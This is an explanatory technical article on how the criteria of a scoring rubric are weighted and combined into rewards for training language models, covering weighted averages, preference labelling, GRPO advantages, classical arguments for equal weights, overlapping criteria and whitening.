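# Weighting the Criteria of a Rubric in Reward Modelling

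## From several criteria to one reward

Rubric weighting means deciding how much each criterion in a scoring rubric counts toward the overall score of a language model's response, when that score is used to train the model. A response can meet some criteria and fail others, for example by being friendly but wrong. Training still requires a single result, either a number or a judgment that the response is better than another, and the weights largely determine that result.

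The question of how to weight criteria arises late in a model's development. Developers first train a model to predict text, then to imitate good answers to instructions, and then to produce responses that score well on some measure of quality. The classic form of that last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which bases the measure on people's choices between pairs of responses (Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead. Medical advice, essays and most everyday requests have no such checker, so researchers have turned to written criteria for them. Constitutional AI pioneered this approach in 2022, according to Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). In that method, written principles guide a model's feedback on responses.

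### Criteria, judges and models

A criterion is one checkable statement about a response, such as "names the correct capital". A dimension is a broad quality, such as accuracy or style, that covers one or more criteria. A rubric is the list of criteria for scoring a response, with or without weights. It can be the same for every prompt or specific to one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question.

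Papers use the word "criterion" in different senses. Shan and Shao use it for a whole quality such as correctness or safety, while Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, use it for a readily verifiable statement. The second, narrower sense is more useful for thinking about weights, because the total weight of a dimension depends partly on how many criteria the rubric's writer happens to put under it.

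The judge scores a response on each criterion. The judge is usually another language model and sometimes a person, but it can be a short program for a requirement like "contains three commas". Some judges return only yes or no, which becomes 1 or 0, and others return a grade, for instance from 0 to 100.

The policy is the model in training. A reward model is a separate model that developers train to score responses, so that the scores predict which of two responses people (or a judge) would prefer. Once trained, it can score new responses without a rubric. If its training labels came from a rubric, the rubric's weights affect its scores only through those labels.

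### The weighted average

Aggregation is the rule that turns the scores on all criteria into one number. The usual rule is a weighted average:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here K is the number of criteria, s_k is the judge's score on criterion k, and w_k is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1 when the scores lie in that range and no weight is negative. The reason Gunjal and colleagues give for dividing is that it makes rewards comparable across prompts whose rubrics differ in length or in weights.

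Multiplying every weight by ten leaves R unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. These ratios determine how the criteria trade off against each other. One rubric from Gunjal and colleagues is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis in the first four hours. Recommending the safe dose of about 150 mEq has weight 5, showing the steps of the calculation has weight 3, and interpreting the patient's base deficit has weight 2. Recommending the safe dose therefore adds as much to R as the other two together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same property, noting that each criterion contributes its share of the total weight however hard it is to satisfy.

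The same rubric ends with a pitfall, an error that loses points, at weight −1. Negative weights can push a score above 1. The positive weights in this rubric add up to 22 and all the weights to 21, so a faultless answer would score 22/21. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deals with this by dividing by the positive weights alone and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. For their training runs, Gunjal and colleagues reworded pitfalls as things done right ("The response avoids misinformation") and gave them a positive weight.

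As an alternative to a weighted average, Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the entire rubric at once, with labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" instead of numerical weights, and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. With this method, nobody has to decide in advance exactly how much each criterion counts relative to the others, but it's also impossible to tell from the rating how the judge weighed them.

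A criterion's assigned weight is the number that a person, a model or a fitting procedure gives it. This often differs from its effective weight, which is how strongly the criterion actually affects the ranking or the training signal.

### The capital of France

Yang and colleagues illustrate what weights do with a small example. A user asks for the capital of France. One response correctly answers Paris and adds nothing, while the other gives a wrong answer under a heading and ends with a friendly closing. The rubric has three yes/no criteria: a correct capital, a heading, and a friendly closing. Under equal weighting, a common default, the correct response scores 1/3 and the wrong one scores 2/3.

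If accuracy has weight a and the heading and the closing each keep weight 1, the correct response scores a/(a + 2) and the wrong one scores 2/(a + 2). They tie at a = 2. In general, accuracy has to outweigh the other two criteria together for the correct response to score higher.

This condition is stricter than it may sound. If someone who believes accuracy matters more than presentation gives accuracy a weight of 1.5 and each of the two style criteria a weight of 1, the wrong answer still ranks first, by 0.57 to 0.43. Making accuracy twice as important as a heading, with a weight of 2, only produces a tie. This happens because the weights apply to individual criteria rather than to whole dimensions, and style has two criteria.

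### Weights that only choose a label

Weights can enter training at two points, with quite different effects. One is the making of preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one of them as better. To label a pair from a rubric, a developer computes R for both responses and marks the higher one, so the label depends only on the sign of the difference in R. For the two answers about France, that difference is (a − 2)/(a + 2). It is 0.2 at a = 3 and 0.875 at a = 30, but the label is the same. Raising a from 1 to 1.9 does not change the label either, because the difference stays negative and the wrong answer is still marked as better. A new set of weights therefore matters only for the pairs whose label it flips.

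Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists to train a policy. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and gave every item an importance from 0 to 100. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the policy. A judge graded each response 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and they averaged the grades to reduce noise. Where a program could check an item, they averaged its result with the judge's grade. They then averaged the item scores, weighted by importance, and marked the higher-scoring response as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".

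Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40% of pairs with the greatest difference on at least one criterion, so the weights did not affect which pairs remained. A pair can pass this filter with a large gap on one criterion but almost none in the weighted total. The two answers about France are such a pair when a is close to 2, and a small change in the weights can then switch which answer the policy learns to imitate. When the researchers used ready-made reward models to label pairs for comparison, they filtered by the gap in overall reward instead. If that filter were applied to a rubric, the weights would determine which pairs remain as well as which answer in each pair is preferred.

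What happens next depends on the method. Viswanathan and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model. The older route trains a reward model first, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives it in the standard form:

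P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r₁ − r₂), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two responses. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible under the formula, which in practice pushes each preferred response's score above the other response's score.

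The formula does not include the weighted totals R. If a rubric with a = 3 labelled the pair about France, the reward model receives only the fact that the plain correct answer won, which means that accuracy outweighed heading and closing together. Each label provides only an inequality like this one, though thousands of labels from pairs with different trade-offs can narrow down the ratios much more closely than a single label can.

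Training can also use the size of a preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, asked annotators how much better the preferred response was, coded as 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better. They tried two changes to the training loss. One requires the preferred response to score higher by a margin that grows with the strength of the preference. The other multiplies the loss on a pair by that strength, which has roughly the effect of showing the model strong preferences more often. On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the plain loss and the margin version both reached 91.5 and the multiplied version 92.7. These strengths were people's overall impressions and did not come from a rubric, but a developer could instead use the weighted gap between two responses' rubric scores. The usual pipeline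 keeps only the sign of that gap.

### Weights inside the reward itself

The other option is to use the weighted average directly as the reward. Gunjal and colleagues did this, without pairs or a reward model. The policy wrote a response, a judge checked it against the rubric, and the weighted average went to the training algorithm. The size of R then matters, as well as the order in which it ranks responses.

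They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that recurs in most work on rubric rewards. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it for mathematical problems in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses (16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*), and each response gets a reward. To calculate a response's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from the response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, the advantage is positive if the response scored above the group mean and negative if it scored below. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage and within limits that prevent abrupt changes.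 Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, needs a second model about the size of the policy to estimate the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group mean.

An invented group of four answers to the question about France shows the contrast with labels. The heading and the closing have weight 1 throughout. Each cell gives the reward, with the advantage in brackets.

| Response | Accuracy weight 1 | Accuracy weight 3 | Accuracy weight 5 |
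|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.33 (−0.30) | 0.60 (+0.51) | 0.71 (+0.73) |
| Wrong, heading and closing | 0.67 (+0.90) | 0.40 (−0.17) | 0.29 (−0.52) |
| Correct, heading only | 0.67 (+0.90) | 0.80 (+1.18) | 0.86 (+1.15) |
| Wrong, plain | 0.00 (−1.51) | 0.00 (−1.52) | 0.00 (−1.36) |

With equal weights, training pushes the policy toward the decorated wrong answer as hard as toward the correct answer with a heading, and pushes it away from the plain correct answer. An accuracy weight of 3 ranks the plain correct answer above the decorated wrong one. Raising the weight from 3 to 5 doesn't change the ranking, so a preference dataset built from all six pairs of these four responses would be identical. The advantages do change. The decorated wrong answer's advantage falls from −0.17 to −0.52, which triples the pressure against it, and the gap between the plain correct answer and the one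 with a heading narrows.

So when the weighted average is the reward, almost any change in the ratios between weights alters the training signal, provided that the criteria in question separate the responses in the group. Multiplying every weight by the same factor has no effect, because the total weight in the formula for R is the same for every response to a given prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In a group of only two responses that do not tie, however, the one with the higher reward always gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, whatever the size of the gap, so the reward carries no more information about the weights than a preference label would.

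## Equal weights and when they change the ranking

When developers need to combine several scores into one number for a dataset or a reward, they often take the mean, which weights the criteria equally without anyone having chosen to. The standard example is UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of AI-scored responses. Four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui, Yuan and colleagues split the judgment into four to make each part less ambiguous. To train a reward model, they averaged the four scores, so each aspect got a quarter of the weight.

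The averages determined which response in each pair was labelled as better, and the gap between them set the margin in the training loss. The equal weights of one quarter therefore influenced both which response the reward model scored higher and how far apart it scored the two.

GPT-4 also gave each response an overall rating while critiquing it, and Cui and colleagues trained a second reward model on those ratings. That model averaged 69.9% accuracy on four test sets of human preferences, compared with 71.0% for the model trained on the averaged aspect scores. This is weak evidence for equal weights because, as they point out, GPT-4 saw all four responses side by side when it scored the aspects but only one at a time when it gave the overall rating, and that alone could explain the gap.

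Most later users got UltraFeedback as ready-made preference pairs. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) took the response with the highest mean score as "chosen" and one of the other three at random as "rejected". Under this rule, the weights matter only if they change which of the four responses comes first. However, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the paired version as using the highest overall score instead. Argilla, the maker of a data-annotation tool, found top overall ratings of 10 on responses with highly negative critiques, and reported the same mismatch in Zephyr's training pairs. If the overall rating did produce the labels, their weights are whatever GPT-4 applied when it gave a single number, and nobody can inspect them. The plain average is also still used, for example in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient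 Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025).

### Drawing principles and adding rewards

Drawing one criterion at random for each comparison can have the same effect as averaging all of them with equal weights. *Constitutional AI* (2022) used 16 principles about harmlessness. For each pair of responses, the researchers drew one principle at random and asked a language model which response was better by that principle. The model's probabilities for the two answers became the label. Because the training loss is linear in the label, the expected loss is the same as if every pair were labelled with the average of all 16 probabilities. Each principle therefore has a weight of 1/16 and was used for about 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons.

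*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) again drew one principle per comparison. It mentions averaging over all the principles as a possible improvement that would take more computation. Averaging would make each label less noisy but would not change the weights.

In *Constitutional AI*, the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness came from the sizes of the two datasets. The preference model was trained on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, which made up 57% of the total. The two datasets used different prompts, so this ratio determined how much training went into each quality rather than setting a trade-off within a single response.

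The most direct way to combine reward terms is to add them. A developer who writes R = accuracy + style + safety has given each term a weight of 1. One of Gunjal and colleagues' methods similarly uses the same generic list of criteria for all prompts ("response is concise", "response contains correct information") and weights each criterion equally. A plain sum treats the terms equally only if they vary over similar ranges. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and style from 0 to 10, style can change the total ten times as much as accuracy can.

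### Equal per criterion, unequal per dimension

Suppose a rubric has eight criteria on style and two on accuracy, all with weight 1, so style gets 80% of the weight. A polished response that fails both accuracy criteria scores 0.8, while a correct response that fails every style criterion scores 0.2. The capital of France example works the same way, with two style criteria and one accuracy criterion.

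Splitting the weight evenly between the two dimensions requires a weight of 4 on each accuracy criterion. Averaging within each dimension and then across dimensions gives the same result, and it keeps the split equal when criteria are added or removed. Under equal weight per criterion, adding two more style criteria lowers accuracy's share from 20% to 17%, even though no weight changes. Gunjal and colleagues hold that factual correctness must outweigh secondary aspects such as stylistic clarity. For accuracy as a whole to outweigh style here, each accuracy criterion would need a weight above 4.

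There is no neutral way to count the criteria in a rubric. In UltraFeedback, truthfulness covers agreement with the prompt and with real-world knowledge, while honesty covers admitting uncertainty. Together they have half the weight, which a reader could see as half for one dimension or a quarter for each of two.

A quality missing from the list has a weight of zero unless it correlates with a listed one. UltraFeedback has no aspect for safety. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 of its pairs with other models. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, while a scorer trained on separate safety data agreed on 45.2%, slightly below chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the labels contain a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A more cautious reading is that safety played almost no part in the labels. On a prompt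 that raises no safety issue, a safety score is mostly noise, which pulls agreement toward 50%.

### The case for equal weights

The case for equal weights comes from psychologists in the 1970s who wanted to predict outcomes such as success in graduate school from several measures. The usual method was regression, which fits the weights to past cases. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) argued that replacing the fitted weights with equal ones reduces predictive accuracy very little.

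Wainer's main theorem concerns k unrelated predictors, standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whose true weights are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75. Using 0.5 for every predictor loses a share of the outcome's variance equal to the sum of the squared errors in the weights. Wainer puts the expected loss at k/96, or about 2% for two predictors. This looks like half the correct figure, because his integral isn't divided by the width of the interval. The mean squared error of each weight is 0.25²/3 = 1/48, which makes the loss about 4% for two predictors. That is still small, even compared with using the exact true weights.

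In practice, the best weights are not known and have to be estimated. Fitted weights pick up noise in the sample and react strongly to a few unusual cases, so they do worse on new data than on the data they were fitted to. Equal weights avoid both problems because they are not estimated from data.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a case where equal weights predicted better than fitted ones. The task was to use exam scores, undergraduate grades and college selectivity to predict how the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students. Predictions from weights fitted on half the sample correlated 0.38 with the ratings in the other half. Predictions from equal weights on the standardised measures correlated 0.48. The admissions committee's own judgments correlated 0.19, though only 23 of the students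 could be included in that comparison. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before they do better than equal ones.

This threshold is easier to reach for some rubrics than for others. A developer with ten fixed criteria and tens of thousands of labelled pairs is far past it, even though a preference label holds less information than a numerical rating. It is much harder to reach when every prompt has its own rubric. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria, which by the same rule would require between 110 and 150 scored responses to a single prompt, and their training sampled 16.

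Dawes also argues that crude weights can work because people are good at identifying which factors matter and whether each counts for or against, but bad at combining them. If the same is true of rubrics, an expert's effort would be more useful in choosing the criteria than in setting their weights.

Wainer's argument for equal weights explicitly assumes that the predictors correlate positively with one another once each points in the right direction. He cites a 1938 theorem by Wilks, which shows that nearly any weighting of a large enough set of intercorrelated predictors gives the same prediction. So if good responses tend to be good on every criterion, it hardly matters which criterion gets the most weight.

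### How many pairs change order

How much it matters can be calculated. Let C be the table of correlations between criteria across responses, with standardised scores. Under weights w, the variance of the total is w′Cw, which means the sum of w_i w_j C_ij over all pairs of criteria i and j, including each criterion with itself. The totals under two weightings w and v have covariance w′Cv, so their correlation is

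r = w′Cv / √(w′Cw · v′Cv)

Now take two random responses and look at the difference between them on each total. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the two differences do as well, and they also correlate at r. The weightings disagree about the pair when one difference is positive and the other negative, which happens with probability

share of pairs ordered differently = arccos(r) / π

At r = 1 this is zero. At r = 0 it is one half, as it should be for two unrelated rankings.

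The table compares equal weights (1, 1, 1, 1) with weights of (4, 2, 1, 1), assuming every pair of criteria has the same correlation. Its figures and the other percentages in this passage were calculated for this report from these assumptions and are not published results.

| Correlation between criteria | Correlation between the two totals | Pairs ordered differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 8.5% |
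| 0 | 0.85 | 17.5% |
| −0.2 | 0.69 | 26% |
| −0.3 | 0.41 | 36% |

For the first row, w′Cw = 10, v′Cv = 43 and w′Cv = 20, which gives r = 20/√430 = 0.96. The table can't go much lower than −0.3, because four criteria can't all correlate with one another below −1/3. At that limit, any gain on one criterion is offset by an equal total loss on the others, so the equal-weight total is the same for all responses.

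Going from equal weights to giving one criterion half of the total is a fairly drastic change. It reverses about one label in twelve when the criteria are positively correlated and more than one in four when they are negatively correlated. Most of the pairs that reverse are close ones. With uncorrelated criteria, a pair whose equal-weight totals differ by a tenth of a standard deviation of the differences has a 44% chance of reversing, while a pair that differs by a full standard deviation has a 5% chance. Dropping the closest half of these pairs, as measured by the equal-weight total, lowers the share that reverses from 17.5% to about 4%.

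Longer rubrics make weights less important only if the criteria correlate positively. When the correlation is 0.5, repeating the weights 4, 2, 1, 1 over 20 criteria instead of four reduces the share of response pairs that change order under equal weights from 8.5% to 4.2%. When the correlation is zero, the share stays at 17.5% however many criteria there are. This follows from Wilks's theorem, because what positively correlated criteria have in common accumulates faster in the total score than what separates them.

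With yes/no criteria, a large part of the effect of unequal weights is to break ties. If a rubric has four unrelated criteria and responses meet each one half the time, equal weights leave 27% of pairs tied. Changing the weights to (4, 2, 1, 1) breaks two thirds of those ties, or 18% of all pairs, and reverses the order of fewer than 5% of all pairs. Typically, a response that meets only the most important criterion now beats one that meets only a minor criterion, where the two were tied before.

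Real correlations between criteria are also less regular. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, noted that the demonstrations in favour of equal weights used idealised sets of items, and asked what happens when the pattern is complex. The rubric with eight style and two accuracy criteria is a simple example of such a pattern. If criteria correlate at 0.5 within a dimension and at zero across dimensions, moving from equal weight per criterion to equal weight per dimension reorders about 18% of pairs. If the correlation across dimensions is −0.2, so that responses with better style tend to be less accurate, the share rises to 24%.

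The row of the table that applies depends a good deal on where the responses come from. Cui and colleagues found that the GPT models scored best on all four aspects and that larger models generally beat smaller ones. A pool of 17 models of very different strength is close to ideal for the classical result, since general ability raises scores on every aspect. Responses sampled from a single policy have no such spread in ability, so their scores on different criteria should correlate less. Equal weights are therefore probably safer for labelling a dataset like UltraFeedback than for scoring a GRPO group.

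### When the policy searches for high scores

The classical result is about prediction across all cases. Training a policy is closer to looking for the best case, and it's not obvious that the result still holds there.

Equal weighting works quite well for selecting from a fixed pool. If two normally distributed totals correlate at r, picking the top response by one of them gets, on average, a fraction r of the improvement available on the other, regardless of the pool's size. Someone whose true priorities are (4, 2, 1, 1) but who selects by equal weights gets 96% of the possible improvement when the criteria correlate at 0.5, and 69% when they correlate at −0.2.

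In training, however, the pool of responses changes. The policy first finds improvements that raise the score on some criteria without lowering it on others, such as adding a missing fact or correcting a format. Once these run out, raising one score increasingly means lowering another. The correlations measured at the start of training then no longer describe the responses the policy is choosing between.

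*Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* (McClelland, 1978) makes the general form of this argument against routinely using equal weights. Someone choosing one option can discard every option that another one matches or beats on all attributes. Among those left, a gain on one attribute always means a loss on some other, so the correlations between attributes turn negative even if they were positive in the full set. For typical trade-offs between two attributes, McClelland put the correlation between −0.7 and −1. With more attributes it is less extreme, but in his simulations the average stayed close to the lowest value possible. For four attributes that value is about −1/3, slightly lower than the correlation in the bottom row of the table above.

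The loss from using equal weights depends on how sharp the trade-off between attributes is. If the best available options lie on a quarter circle, so that the squares of the two attributes add up to 1, and the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the best option is (0.95, 0.32), worth 0.79. Equal weights select (0.71, 0.71), worth 0.71, or 90% of the maximum. Reversing the true weights to 0.25 and 0.75 selects (0.32, 0.95), worth 0.47. Equal weights always keep at least 91.7% of the maximum when the trade-off is very mild, but they can lose nearly half when it is severe. In an example with real attributes, an automobile club rated 24 cars on 11 qualities. The car ranked first under equal weights was worth 59 by the club's own weights, while the best car was worth 68.

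*Constitutional AI* provides some direct evidence that language models run into such trade-offs. A model revised its answers to provocative prompts several times to make them less harmful. With each revision, the harmlessness score rose and the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness fell. A preference model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons scored the later revisions higher. Because the criteria conflict here, their relative weights decide whether another revision counts as an improvement.

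McClelland assumes that no option is best on every criterion, but for many prompts one is. For example, a response can name Paris, have a heading and end with a friendly closing. That response gets the top score under any positive weights, so a policy that searches well enough will find it whatever the weights are. The weights only affect how quickly and in what order the policy learns to meet the criteria. Unlike Wainer's reason for weights not to matter, this one doesn't require the criteria to be correlated. It fails when no response can meet all the criteria, or when the policy isn't capable of producing one that does.

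Weights therefore matter most where criteria conflict. If two yes/no criteria cannot both be met, such as "stays under 100 words" and "explains all six causes", equal weights give the same reward whichever one a response meets. With any difference in weight, however small, the best response is the one that meets the heavier criterion, so only the order of the weights matters. McClelland reached a similar conclusion for graded attributes. On the quarter circle, with a true weight of 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95% of the maximum value. For the 24 cars, weights based only on the rank order of the 11 qualities led to the same choice of car as the club's own weights.

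## Criteria that overlap

A rubric that states the same requirement twice counts it twice. Two criteria with weight 1 that always get the same score add as much to the total as one with weight 2. In the capital of France example, the plain correct answer beats the decorated wrong one by 3 points to 2 when accuracy has weight 3. If the rubric's writer adds "introduces the answer with a title" next to "has a heading", the two answers tie at 3 points.

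Partial overlap has a partial effect. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, work this out for several rewards added together, and the same algebra applies to criteria. With standardised scores, the covariance between the total and criterion k is

w_k + the sum of w_j ρ_jk over all other criteria j

where ρ_jk is the correlation between criteria j and k. If two criteria each have weight 1 and correlate at 0.5, the total moves with each of them as though its weight were 1.5.

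Criteria can overlap even when their wording does not. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with separate rewards for accuracy, format, length and structure. They set the other rewards to zero whenever accuracy was zero, so the rewards tended to rise and fall together. At the correlations they measured, the cross terms between rewards made up 34% of the variance of the weighted sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

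Whether overlap needs correcting depends on what a weight is supposed to mean. Olaleye and colleagues point out that if a weight is the value of one point on its reward, a plain weighted sum is already right. A correction makes sense if the weight is meant to apply only to what the reward measures apart from the others. Restating the heading was an accident, but a response that is correct and also cites a source may deserve credit for both, even if the two usually go together.

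### Removing duplicates

The simplest remedy is to delete repeated criteria before scoring, but it's not obvious how much to delete. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had one language model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist). They pooled the criteria, each of which had a weight from 1 to 3, and deleted one only if its text exactly matched an earlier one, keeping the earlier one's weight. They kept paraphrases because, they argue, when several roles independently ask for similar things, the agreement can signal that those things are important, and merging the criteria would weaken that signal.

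One of their examples is the question "What is huli?", where "huli" has several meanings. The rubric from a single generic prompt has six criteria, and the one about multiple meanings has 2 of the 13 points, or 15%. The pooled rubric has separate criteria for whether the response addresses the ambiguity, whether its certainty is appropriate for a word with several meanings, and whether it indicates when the user needs to clarify. Together these have 7 of 24 points, or 29%. The pooled rubric gave a higher score to the answer marked as better in the dataset, while the generic one gave both answers the same score.

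Fu and colleagues also had a language model merge overlapping criteria and remove conflicting ones, and accuracy fell with every judge they tried. With Qwen2.5-32B as the judge, it fell from 65.3% to 59.2% on RewardBench-2, where a correct answer has to outscore three wrong ones, and from 65.1% to 57.1% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs with one objectively correct answer each.

This is only weak evidence that repetition signals importance. Removing the conflicting criteria may have caused some of the drop in accuracy. Ties may have contributed too, because a shorter list of yes/no criteria gives more responses the same score, and RewardBench-2 counts a tie as an error. Pooling five runs of one generic prompt also raised accuracy with the smallest judge, from 40.3% to 43.9%, even though agreement between those runs is little evidence of importance. The five roles are prompts to the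 same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five people would be.

### Whitening the scores

Whitening keeps every criterion but adjusts the weights for correlation. It turns correlated measurements into uncorrelated ones with equal variance. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD).

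In RRD, a language model drafts criteria after seeing eight sample responses to the prompt. If more than two of the eight meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. RRD discards criteria that largely repeat others or that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's, and it stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Splitting broad criteria makes some overlap likely, even after filtering.

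The weights come from a bound on how often the rubric picks the wrong response. Each criterion gives a verdict on a pair of responses. Its edge, μ_k, is how far the verdict leans toward the truly better response on average, so a criterion with an edge of 0 is no better than guessing. The rest of the verdict is noise, and Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the noise across criteria. If the noise has no heavy tails,

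P(wrong response picked) ≤ exp(−½ × (w′μ)² / (w′Σw))

The upper limit on the error rate falls as the ratio (w′μ)² / (w′Σw) rises. The numerator grows when criteria with a large edge get more weight, and the denominator grows when heavily weighted criteria tend to make the same mistakes.

In the simplest case, all criteria have the same weight, edge and noise variance, and every pair has correlation ρ. Then m criteria are equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, seven criteria are equivalent to 2.5 independent ones and twenty to 3.0, so nearly tripling the length of the rubric adds only about half an independent criterion.

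The weights that maximise the ratio are proportional to Σ⁻¹μ, but estimating μ requires preference labels. Shen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the useful information is spread evenly over the criteria once whitening has removed the correlations. The weights are then proportional to Σ^(−1/2)·1, where 1 is a vector of ones, and computing them requires only the criteria's scores on a set of responses.

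This shortcut has two problems. First, two criteria can correlate because they repeat each other or because good responses tend to meet both. The bound penalises only shared noise, but shared noise cannot be separated from shared quality using unlabelled scores, so whitening discounts both. Second, estimating the covariance takes a lot of data. Without further adjustment, a covariance table for 20 criteria cannot be inverted unless it is based on more than 20 responses.

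Shen and colleagues compared three sets of weights for RRD rubrics on 350 pairs from JudgeBench and 10,200 human preferences from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the label.

| Weights | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
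| Uniform | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Assigned by a language model | 72.4 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| Whitened | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Whitened weights did best in all four columns. With GPT-4o, their lead over model-assigned weights is only about three pairs on JudgeBench, but their 1.1-point lead on PPE is measured on far more data. Uniform weights account for 14.4 of the 17.7 points GPT-4o gains over no rubric on JudgeBench, so most of that gain comes from the criteria rather than the weights. Part of the rest may come from breaking ties, which almost any unequal weights would do. Comparing whitened weights with slightly random ones would show how much tie-breaking contributes.

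Allowing 20 rejected proposals instead of 15 lowered GPT-4o's JudgeBench accuracy from 70.0% to 66.3% with uniform weights and from 72.4% to 67.1% with model-assigned weights, but barely changed it with whitened weights (73.3% to 73.1%). This pattern is consistent with later criteria mostly repeating earlier ones. However, accuracy with uniform weights also fell by 1.2 points between 5 and 10 rejections and then rose by 2.6 points at 15, so some of the drop at 20 is probably noise.

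Whitened weights also did best when the scores served as rewards in training. Model-assigned weights did worse than uniform weights here, although they had done better when the judge was picking responses. On BiGGen Bench, a test of open-ended tasks, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9 before training. It reached 82.8 after training with whitened weights, 81.3 with uniform weights and 80.6 with model-assigned weights. Llama 3.1 8B started at 67.0 and reached 71.1, 68.6 and 68.0, in the same order.

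### How much overlap remains

Whitening reduces double counting but does not eliminate it. If two criteria have unit variance, correlate at ρ and are unrelated to the rest of the rubric, each gets a weight of 1/√(1 + ρ), while a criterion unrelated to any other gets 1. This is because multiplying the pair's correlation matrix by the vector (1, 1) scales the vector by 1 + ρ, so multiplying Σ^(−1/2) by it scales it by 1/√(1 + ρ).

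At ρ = 0.5, each criterion gets a weight of 0.82, and the pair gets 1.63 in total. As ρ approaches 1, each weight approaches 0.71, so two perfect copies count 1.41 times rather than once. In general, r copies count √r times, so a requirement stated four times still gets double weight.

The square root comes from assuming that the criteria are equally informative after whitening. If they were equally informative before whitening, the best weights would be proportional to Σ⁻¹·1. Each of the two criteria would then get 1/(1 + ρ), and two perfect copies would together get the weight of one criterion.

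### When a weight turns negative

RRD starts from equal weights. Olaleye and colleagues whiten rewards that already have unequal weights, by multiplying Σ^(−1/2) by the chosen weights instead of by ones. For two rewards with weights a > b, the lighter one ends up with

(a + b) / (2√(1 + ρ)) − (a − b) / (2√(1 − ρ))

Whitening two positively correlated rewards shrinks the part they share and amplifies the difference between them. If their weights are a and b, with a greater than b, amplifying the difference raises the heavier reward's effective weight relative to the lighter one's. Once the correlation ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), the lighter reward's effective weight becomes negative, and the policy gains by lowering that reward. For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55.

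| Correlation | Weights 1 and 1 become | Weights 1.0 and 0.3 become |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.99 and 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 0.80 and 0.80 | 1.04 and 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 and 0.75 | 1.27 and −0.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.71 and 0.71 | 2.94 and −2.01 |

The threshold above which two criteria reverse is lower when their weights are more unequal. It is 0.92 for weights of 3 and 2, and 0.38 for weights of 5 and 1.

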